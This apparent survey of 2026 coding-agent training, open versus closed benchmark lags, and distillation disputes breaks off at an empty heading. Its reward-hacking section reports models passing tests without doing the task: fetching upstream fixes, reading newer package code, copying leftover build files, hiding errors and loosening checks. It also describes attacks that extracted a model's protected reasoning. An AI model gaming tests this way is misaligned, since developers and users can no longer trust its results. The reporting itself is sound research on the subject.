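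The researchers trained the model on 1,952 Python tasks. It solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning, 58.2% after ordinary GRPO and 63.8% with the extra rewards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with changes across several files, the scores were 30.8%, 33.9% and 39.3%. The model also needed fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 82 instead of 114. Removing the test-based reward lowered the SWE-bench Verified score to 60.7%, while removing the file-based one lowered it only to 62.0%, so progress on the tests was the more useful signal. The method requires advance information about which files matter and which tests should change, and developers have that only for tasks they have prepared.

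Another approach, *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reuses the good part of a failed attempt. It saves the sandbox after every step, then has the model read the verifier's feedback, go back to a promising point and try again from there. For the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 model, this beat ordinary GRPO by 13.9 points on average across three benchmarks and cut the time per training step by 39.5%. Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three, which suggests that reinforcement learning on one kind of task can damage other skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GRPO lowered the model's score from 49.4% to 39.3%, while SPROUT raised it to 64.0%.

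### Skills that don't transfer between harnesses

A model that learns in one harness may do worse in another. When the Qwen Team mid-trained models on runs from a single harness, scores in that harness kept rising with more data, but the gains carried over poorly to others. One cause is that harnesses expect tool calls in different formats. In the team's tests on the formats of five programming tools, GLM-4.7, a strong open-weight model from Z.ai, got 100% right in one and 0% in another. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7%. Its training data contained 21 formats, and the team found that adding formats improved the score on SWE-bench Verified even when the amount of data stayed the same.

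Training in several harnesses at once produced only small gains in one study, which suggests that format is not the whole problem. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded a small Qwen model, with 8 billion weights, attempting 183 tasks in four harnesses, and used those attempts for reinforcement learning. On the same harnesses, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose by 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on whether they compared attempts within one harness or across all four. They found no clear gain on a fifth harness the model had never used. The choice of harness mattered far more, with a gap of 7.13 points between the best and the worst.

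Larger models have transferred much better to harnesses they weren't trained in. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 in four simple harnesses and tested it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. Its average DeepSWE score in the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between its scores in familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code in only one kind of harness, but its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score in a different one rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. It also completed 5 of 20 very long tasks in Claude Code, up from 1.

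These results don't necessarily conflict. The 8-billion-weight model solved only about 6% of the tasks, so it had few successes to learn from, and it trained on a fixed set of old attempts while the larger models kept generating new ones. A stronger model may learn habits that are useful in any harness, such as rereading the requirements before it stops. But neither of the larger studies compared training in many harnesses with equally long training in one, so they can't show how much the variety itself helped. Le and colleagues note that Moonshot varied the harness while training Kimi K3. This may be one reason K3 scored almost the same in Kimi Code and mini-SWE-agent.

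### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning rewards any attempt that passes the tests, even if it doesn't do the task. Passing the tests without doing the task is a form of reward hacking. Coding tasks are especially open to it because most come from public projects, where the real fix already exists. If a copy of the fix is still in the sandbox or on the internet, the agent can look it up.

The Qwen Team expected this and removed the later history of each project from the sandbox. This worked until the model improved and began trying to reconnect the project to GitHub or download a fresh copy. The team kept internet access on, because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but blocked any command that combined a code repository's address with a download tool, and told the agent why. After reading a sample of attempts, the team concluded that the cheating had effectively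 stopped. During training with this rule, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130 as the model learned to work on problems for longer.

One of Xiaomi's cases suggests that such a rule is too narrow. An agent that had to fix a bug in pytest, a testing program, installed a newer version and read the corrected code there. The install command contains no repository address, so the Qwen rule as described would allow it. Cutting off the internet isn't enough either. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that found a finished copy of the missing code in a folder left over from building the project, and copied it into place.

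Xiaomi cut off network access to such fixes, deleted leftover files, and trained an agent to attack the training environments. The agent found many ways to cheat that the team had missed. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no more. During the main training run, a grading model checked for cheating in groups of attempts that included both passes and failures, and set the reward to zero for confirmed cases. These stayed below 2% of attempts, but the true rate could be higher because the grader may have missed some.

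A milder problem is code that passes the tests without cheating but is bad in other ways. A model that Xiaomi trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added code for situations that might never arise. This raises the chance of passing an unknown test but makes the program harder to maintain. Xiaomi therefore had the grading model compare the successful attempts at each task and shift some of the advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Patches became smaller and stayed closer to the task.

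Users may see the effects of weak defences after release. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model in a small test still searched for leaked answers, mostly on the hardest tasks.

### One finished model

The Qwen Team trained four specialist models, for software engineering, web development, programming questions and work in everyday coding tools, and then distilled them into one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved between 70.6% and 71.3% of the tasks across three harnesses, while Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best closed models, solved between 77.8% and 79.0%. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Pro, where Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 42.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.6% in SWE-agent. The team attributes the remaining gap on large, complex tasks partly to the model's small size and lower training compute.

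### The cost of entry

Few organisations could pay for a training run like Xiaomi's, but a newcomer can skip most of it by starting from an existing open-weight model. SERA, a family of coding agents from Ai2, starts from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and uses only supervised training. Its largest version, with 32 billion weights, solves 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. According to Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* (2026), it takes about $400 of computing to match the previous best open-source model, and up to $12,000 to rival the best industry models of the same size. SERA itself cost about $2,000, or 40 days on one GPU, and one researcher did most of the work.

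The savings come from not having to set up each project or run tests to check the code. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) gave a larger open-weight model a vague instruction, for example telling it that there was a certain type of bug near a randomly chosen function. The model changed the code, whether or not there was a real bug, and then described the change. It then tried to make the same change again, using only the description. If the second attempt reproduced enough lines of the first, the run could go into the training data. For example, if the first patch had ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, the overlap would be 0.6.

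Surprisingly, these runs were as useful for training as ones with stricter verification, at least at the scale Shen and colleagues tried. SERA learns by imitation, so it can learn how to search a project and edit a file from a run even if the final patch is wrong. The Qwen Team and Xiaomi had more reason to be careful with their tests, because in reinforcement learning the test result determines the reward, so a bad test does more harm.

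Shen and colleagues estimate, from curves fitted to their results, that SERA matched the performance of SkyRL, an open reinforcement learning system, at a 26th of the cost. The estimate excludes what other developers spent on Qwen 3 and the GLM teacher models. Training at this low a cost therefore depends on other developers continuing to give away good models. Shen and colleagues accept that imitation is largely limited by the teacher, and that further progress at the frontier may require reinforcement learning.

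Cheap training may matter more for companies that want a model specialised in their own code. For $1,300, Ai2 trained versions of SERA on 8,000 runs from a single project. On tasks from Django, a web framework, the specialised model scored 52.2% and its teacher, which has more than three times as many weights, scored 51.2%. On SymPy, a mathematics library, the scores were 51.1% and 48.9%. Differences of one or two points could be chance, so these results show that a small model can match its teacher on code from a project it was trained on, but not that it can reliably beat it. Django and SymPy are also public, so Qwen 3 was probably pretrained on their code, but it would not have been pretrained on a company's private code.

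### What the recipes leave out

Published recipes explain their methods much better than their data and computing power. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* lists its practice tasks by programming language, names its 21 tool formats and describes safeguards against cheating. It does not state how much computing power was used or the proportions of the mid-training mixture, and it describes some of the data only as in-house. A competitor could follow the method but would have to guess how much the training cost.

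Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active weights and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so pretraining took roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Xiaomi also published its reinforcement learning costs, its training software, a selection of its practice tasks and a small model trained on MiMo's outputs. But the $2.6 million it reports for Pro covers only reinforcement learning, and some of the practice tasks came from paid suppliers or from requests by Xiaomi's own employees, so other developers can't simply download them.

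Ai2 released the most material: SERA's weights, its code and all 200,000 recorded runs. Anyone can repeat Ai2's work, but that work started from Qwen 3, whose training data Alibaba has not published.

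## How far behind closed models are they?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as the best closed model of three months earlier. Other estimates of the lag range from one to ten months. They differ mainly in the tests they use and in which dates they count as the start and end of the lag.

### Counting the days

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the time between the day customers could first use a closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over long periods.

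K3.1 Pro scores 337 on this index. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on September 1, and Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days. The same method gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

By December 3, the figure for K3.1 Pro had risen from 64 days to 93, although the model hadn't changed, and Ergo's had risen to 177. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. The 93 days are the age of the level that open-weight models have reached, which increases daily until somebody publishes better weights. Neither number predicts how long open-weight developers will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9 and scores 368.

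The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot started selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, and counting to that day gives 52 days. Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) put the gap at one month in its headline. That might refer to the 31 days since the release of Claude Opus 5.5, but K3.1 Pro scored three points below Opus 5.5 on the index the article cites. The announcement date works for a customer who only wants a cheaper service, but a company that wants to run or modify the model itself should count to the day the weights are released.

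### The main estimates

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed models on average, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

An example from Epoch's table shows how much a small difference in score can change the lag. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, K2.6 was 153 days behind, or about five months. If K2.6 had scored two points less, it would have been measured against GPT-5, and the lag would have been 256 days. Epoch's confidence range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so an error of two points is quite possible. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and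 cancels out in a comparison, but a lag in days is still less exact than it looks.

Another method skips the index and compares models on one benchmark at a time. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a score, say 50%, and an open-weight model passing it. Measuring this at steps of about 5% on 17 benchmarks, with results up to roughly the spring of 2026, gives about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are mostly kept from developers. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

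Cloutier and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. They argue that no single set of tests suits the whole period, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer distinguishes between models. So they split the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and chose different benchmarks for each. They scaled the scores on each test so that the era's best result was 100, then averaged them. Then they measured how long open-weight models took to match each era's first closed model.

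In the early scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, against 39.9 for Llama 2, the first open model to come near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B overtook it in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI began offering GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's o1. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up roughly halves with each era.

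A fifth estimate uses the length of tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so this gap puts open models 4.4 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla advocates for open models and that its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla's estimate is easier to believe, though, because it is close to Epoch's.

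| Estimate | Tests | What it times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Each open release against the first closed model at its level | 64 days for K3.1 Pro at release, 93 on December 3; 177 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, about spring 2026 | 9 public, 8 private | First closed and first open model to pass each score | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
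| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | A new set for each era | Catching up with the first closed model of the era | 8.5 months, then 4.8 or 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's task lengths | Distance between two fitted trends | 4.4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests can double the measured lag even when the starting point is the same. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues start their reasoning era on the same day, but on their tests R1 was still 12.1 points short. An updated R1 closed that gap only in May 2025, so they put the lag at 8.5 months.

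Whether open-weight models seem to be catching up faster depends largely on how long they took to match o1. If R1 matched it after 4.3 months, the agentic era's 4.8-month lag is no improvement, but if matching o1 took 8.5 months, the lag has nearly halved. The agentic figure is also debatable, because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests and took 6 months to match. The halving is a weak basis for a forecast, since there are only three eras and where each one starts is a judgement. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the lag in 2026 has been far shorter than the year and a half it took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo.

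All of these estimates count from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting from then would increase Ergo's lag at release from 175 days to 289. That would overstate the difference between the companies, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before its release on December 1. These delays don't matter to customers, but they do matter when estimating what the leading labs can do today.

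### Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE

Indexes mix programming with science questions, office work and much else. Two tests come up most often for coding agents in particular.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to do at a computer's command line, such as repairing a database, training a model, writing a mathematical proof or making a 3D design, and a program checks the result. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks and has become too easy for the best models. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed four closed models between 85% and 88% on October 1. Version 3.0 has 74 much harder tasks. The Terminal-Bench team reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of them, Claude Fable 5 33.8%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 only 5.1%. Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0, so an easy test can make a large difference between models look small.

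Version 4.0 keeps 66 of the 74 tasks and gives agents up to eight hours for each. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks that the latest models always solved, two whose solutions were public, two that models refused to do, and two with other defects.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI says Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The agents work without internet access, and hand-written tests check what the program does, so any correct solution can pass. On the public leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent and attempts the full set four times. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* says the solutions need 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, though the instructions are half as long.

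When Datacurve published the first results in May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, solved 24%. By September, Kimi K3 had reached 68.5%, less than six points behind GPT-6 Astra. Datacurve changed its grading in June, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change could hardly explain a rise of more than 40 points.

The table lists recent results on both tests. The DeepSWE scores come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which records who ran each test.

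| Test | Model | Weights | Score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 67.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 65.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 64.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 77.9 | Google DeepMind |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 75.5 | Moonshot AI |
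| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 74.3 | Anthropic |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 74.1 | Datacurve |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Kimi K3 | Open | 68.5 | Datacurve |

K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which includes closed models from November. But it is fairer to consider it level with the leading closed models on this test, because its two-point lead amounts to little more than one of the 66 tasks. The lead is also smaller than the 3.1-point margin of error that Snorkel AI gives for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 64.8% in Snorkel's list.

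### Harness and effort

A model's benchmark score depends on the harness it runs in, and the scores of some open-weight models have varied much more between harnesses than those of closed models. The next table compares Kimi K2.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.0, using scores that Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0* collected in February 2026.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gap |
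|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2, JSON format | 57.3 | 49.4 | 7.9 |
| Terminus 2, XML format | 58.4 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen Code | 51.7 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| Claude Code | 53.9 | 9.0 | 44.9 |

The first two rows use the same harness and differ only in the format of the model's replies, yet the gap more than doubles. K2.5 hardly works in Claude Code. Someone could therefore make open-weight models look close behind by citing only the first row, or far behind by citing only the last. Newer models cope better with different harnesses. Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro mostly in Claude Code, and K3 scored about the same on DeepSWE in two very different harnesses.

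The harness affects closed models' scores too. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Developers' own reports differ even more. R&D World (2026) found that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got about 81% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent. That difference of about seven points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking.

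Most models now also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. An Anthropic model tested on DeepSWE in July 2026 scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum. Kimi K3 at maximum effort would tie with the Anthropic model's maximum-effort score and beat its low-effort score by 11 points. Higher effort costs more, so a comparison at maximum effort may not reflect what customers run.

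Moonshot's launch figures put K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found from the footnotes that Moonshot had run its own model at maximum effort, while the rivals' scores came from a mixture of leaderboards, other companies' publications and Moonshot's own runs. Maier concludes that the comparisons are not like for like. However, the independent result for K3.1 Pro was slightly higher than Moonshot's.

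Other launch results were further from the frontier or harder to check. On BenchCAD, in which models write code to reconstruct 3D objects, K3.1 Pro scored 92.7%, while the two closed models scored about 96%. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3, but nobody outside the company can repeat that test.

### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

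Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of agentic tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and largely to the limits of the tests. A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, and the model may not improve as much at other tasks.

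Their remark is one office's impression, and their ranking of the two models was unusual. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 in July and placed it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot AI said in its launch post that K3 trailed both overall. Snorkel AI (2026) described K3's results on Senior SWE-Bench, another coding test, as "last-gen performance at low cost". Most tests were therefore consistent with the staff's preference, except for the set that Cloutier and colleagues put together.

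The longer lag on private benchmarks is stronger evidence. One explanation is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data. Training on similar tasks can also raise a score, even if no answers leak. Neither problem is limited to open-weight models. The models that reproduced fixes from SWE-bench Verified from memory were all closed. The closed Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). Benchmarks favor open-weight models only if these problems inflate their scores more than those of closed models.

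The private tests suggest a longer lag than the public ones, but they also differ in other ways. All the reasoning-focused tests in the comparison are private, and the lag in reasoning may be longer. Some testers also run Chinese models through outside inference providers to keep their questions secret, and a provider's faulty setup can lower the score. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could inflate closed models' scores. All three factors would make the private lag look longer than it is for programming, so contamination and practice alone probably don't explain the whole difference between 4–6 and 8–10 months.

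Tests of professional judgement show a wide gap for K3.1 Pro as well. In the results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, it solved 16.7% of sudo L7, a set of 60 coding tasks about choosing designs and spotting hidden risks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 50.6%, and Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro had matched on the Progress Index, solved 32.2%. But two other closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, each solved only 16.1%. On this test, Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of all other developers, open or closed. On Surge AI's finance test, K3.1 Pro scored 17%, slightly less than Fable 5. By Raschka's method, that would make K3.1 Pro's lag at release at least 148 days, more than twice the 64 days on the Progress Index.

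For a good deal of routine programming, however, the lag may not matter. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 realistic tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, and ran each task three times. Kimi K3 and Fable 5 both solved 90%, while Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 solved 92%. With scores this high, the test can't show which model is better at harder work.

The results suggest that popular public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models, mostly for long tasks with vague instructions. They don't support the stronger claim that the scores are meaningless. Artificial Analysis confirmed Moonshot's best-known coding result, and K3 did well on DeepSWE, which Datacurve designed to prevent memorization.

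### After the November releases

The lag also depends on when it is measured. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so an open-weight model can be nearly level with closed models one month and clearly behind the next.

On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the gap narrowed and then widened. The best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and Mozilla counted a gap of 3 points on September 1. On October 23, the day K3.1 Pro became available, Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it had scored 55, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 but ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. By December 4, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2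 and other closed models, the gap to the top closed models was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis occasionally revises this index, so the older gaps are on a somewhat different scale, but K3.1 Pro was also 31 points behind Fable 5.2 on the more stable Progress Index.

The November models changed the comparison less for coding alone. K3.1 Pro still leads them on Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the DeepSWE score Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 is about a point below the one Moonshot reports for K3.1 Pro. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. A company choosing a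 coding agent in December 2026 could find K3.1 Pro much closer to the best closed models than the general indexes suggest, especially for well-defined tasks that come with tests.

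## How much of the catching up depends on closed models' outputs and restricted chips?

Several Chinese developers have very probably trained their models on text generated by closed models, and Moonshot AI reportedly relies on American chips in data centres outside China. Nobody has shown publicly how much either has helped. Their accusers have published little of their evidence, and the developers have not published their training data.

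### What a closed model gives away

A developer that distils its own model can save both the model's text and the probability it assigns to every token in its vocabulary, then train a student model to match those probabilities. A customer of a closed service usually sees only the output tokens, and often only a summary of the model's reasoning.

That text is still very useful for training a coding agent. The harness runs on the customer's side, so it can record every tool call, result and edit. In the example of the shop's catalogue pages, the record would show that the agent searched for "page", got the first fix wrong, read the failed test and then corrected the sales report. A student model that imitates thousands of such runs can pick up the same habits. The record might not show why the agent suspected the sales report.

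A closed model can also grade another model's attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude for both. In principle, a model trained this way can become better than the model that grades it.

A closed model's answers don't reveal its architecture or the software that trained it, and they can't replace pretraining. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the ability of a model trained on those answers depends partly on how many its developer can collect and partly on the computing power available for training. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. At 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would contain 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the 30 trillion that Xiaomi used to pretrain its larger model. But if each exchange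 was one step of a hundred-step task, the same exchanges would make 34,000 complete runs, and Ai2 needed only 8,000 to specialise SERA in a single project. Copied text could therefore matter a great deal in the later stages of training.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from proxy services that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

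Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's distillation while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic competes with all three companies and did not publish the underlying records, but this is the most specific evidence any accuser has described. The conduct it describes is a breach of contract, as the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate. Distillation itself is a normal technique that closed labs also use to make smaller versions of their own models.

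Anthropic later reported larger figures. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had identified distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation and includes Xiaomi among the seven labs. If Xiaomi was one of them, its training recipe, one of the best documented for an open-weight agent, may omit the use of Claude's outputs.

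In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused "mostly China-based" groups of large-scale distillation. On July 22 he wrote on social media that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let the government act against particular companies without restricting open weights in general. Researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence, according to Shen's South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

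The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory in September, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens through distillation since late 2024. The agencies repeat the claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. They also call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models.

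The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't describe how the original R1 was made. China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

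OpenAI published its own case on September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers took the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI's service sends to customers' software, copied it into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain language. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it shut the campaign down on July 28. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it gave no technical evidence for this. K3 had launched in mid-July, before the campaign peaked, so this case is more relevant to K3.1 Pro than to K3.

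### Moonshot's reply

The day before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot AI's enterprise business, had denied the rumours that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its original architecture. Huang named three techniques. The first is a new optimiser, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. Huang said it lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. The second is a form of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. When the context window grows tenfold, the training cost of this form also grows tenfold, compared with about a hundredfold for standard attention. The third changes how information passes between layers and makes the model 25% more efficient to run.

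None of these could have come from Claude's answers, and anyone can inspect K3's architecture in the published files. Even a critic at OpenAI, Dean Ball, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to the Chinese newspaper that reported Huang's remarks. But Huang's denial doesn't address the whole charge. An original architecture makes training cheaper but doesn't show where the training data came from, so K3 could have a new design and still have used a lot of Claude's text in its later training.

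Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios by saying that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joking that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Xia's starting date is doubtful, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 in early June, withdrew it worldwide later that month after a US export order, and may have restored it on July 1. Still, Moonshot had at most about five weeks, which is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them near the end of training. Moonshot also had far longer to collect answers from older Claude models.

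### Two pieces of indirect evidence

K3 came close to the best closed models at programming but did far worse in a British and American government test of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of hacking. The testers had switched off the closed models' filters, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

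The pattern fits, but it has other explanations. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking than on programming, which is what its customers pay for. K3.1 Pro also scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Unless Moonshot found a way around the filters, it can evidently improve a skill without many closed-model examples of it.

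K3.1 Pro is also the main evidence in Moonshot's favour. Chinese developers released no major flagship models for about two months after K3, while Anthropic and OpenAI were tightening their defences. To many people, the pause looked like proof that the labs had depended on copying. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap again in October, and the Chinese commentator She Zongming called this the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

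It counts against the strongest version of that claim. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot could have used any text it had collected before the defences improved. The defences were also still weak. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time. The rate fell to 0.2% only with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's next flagship will be a better test.

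### Chips in other countries

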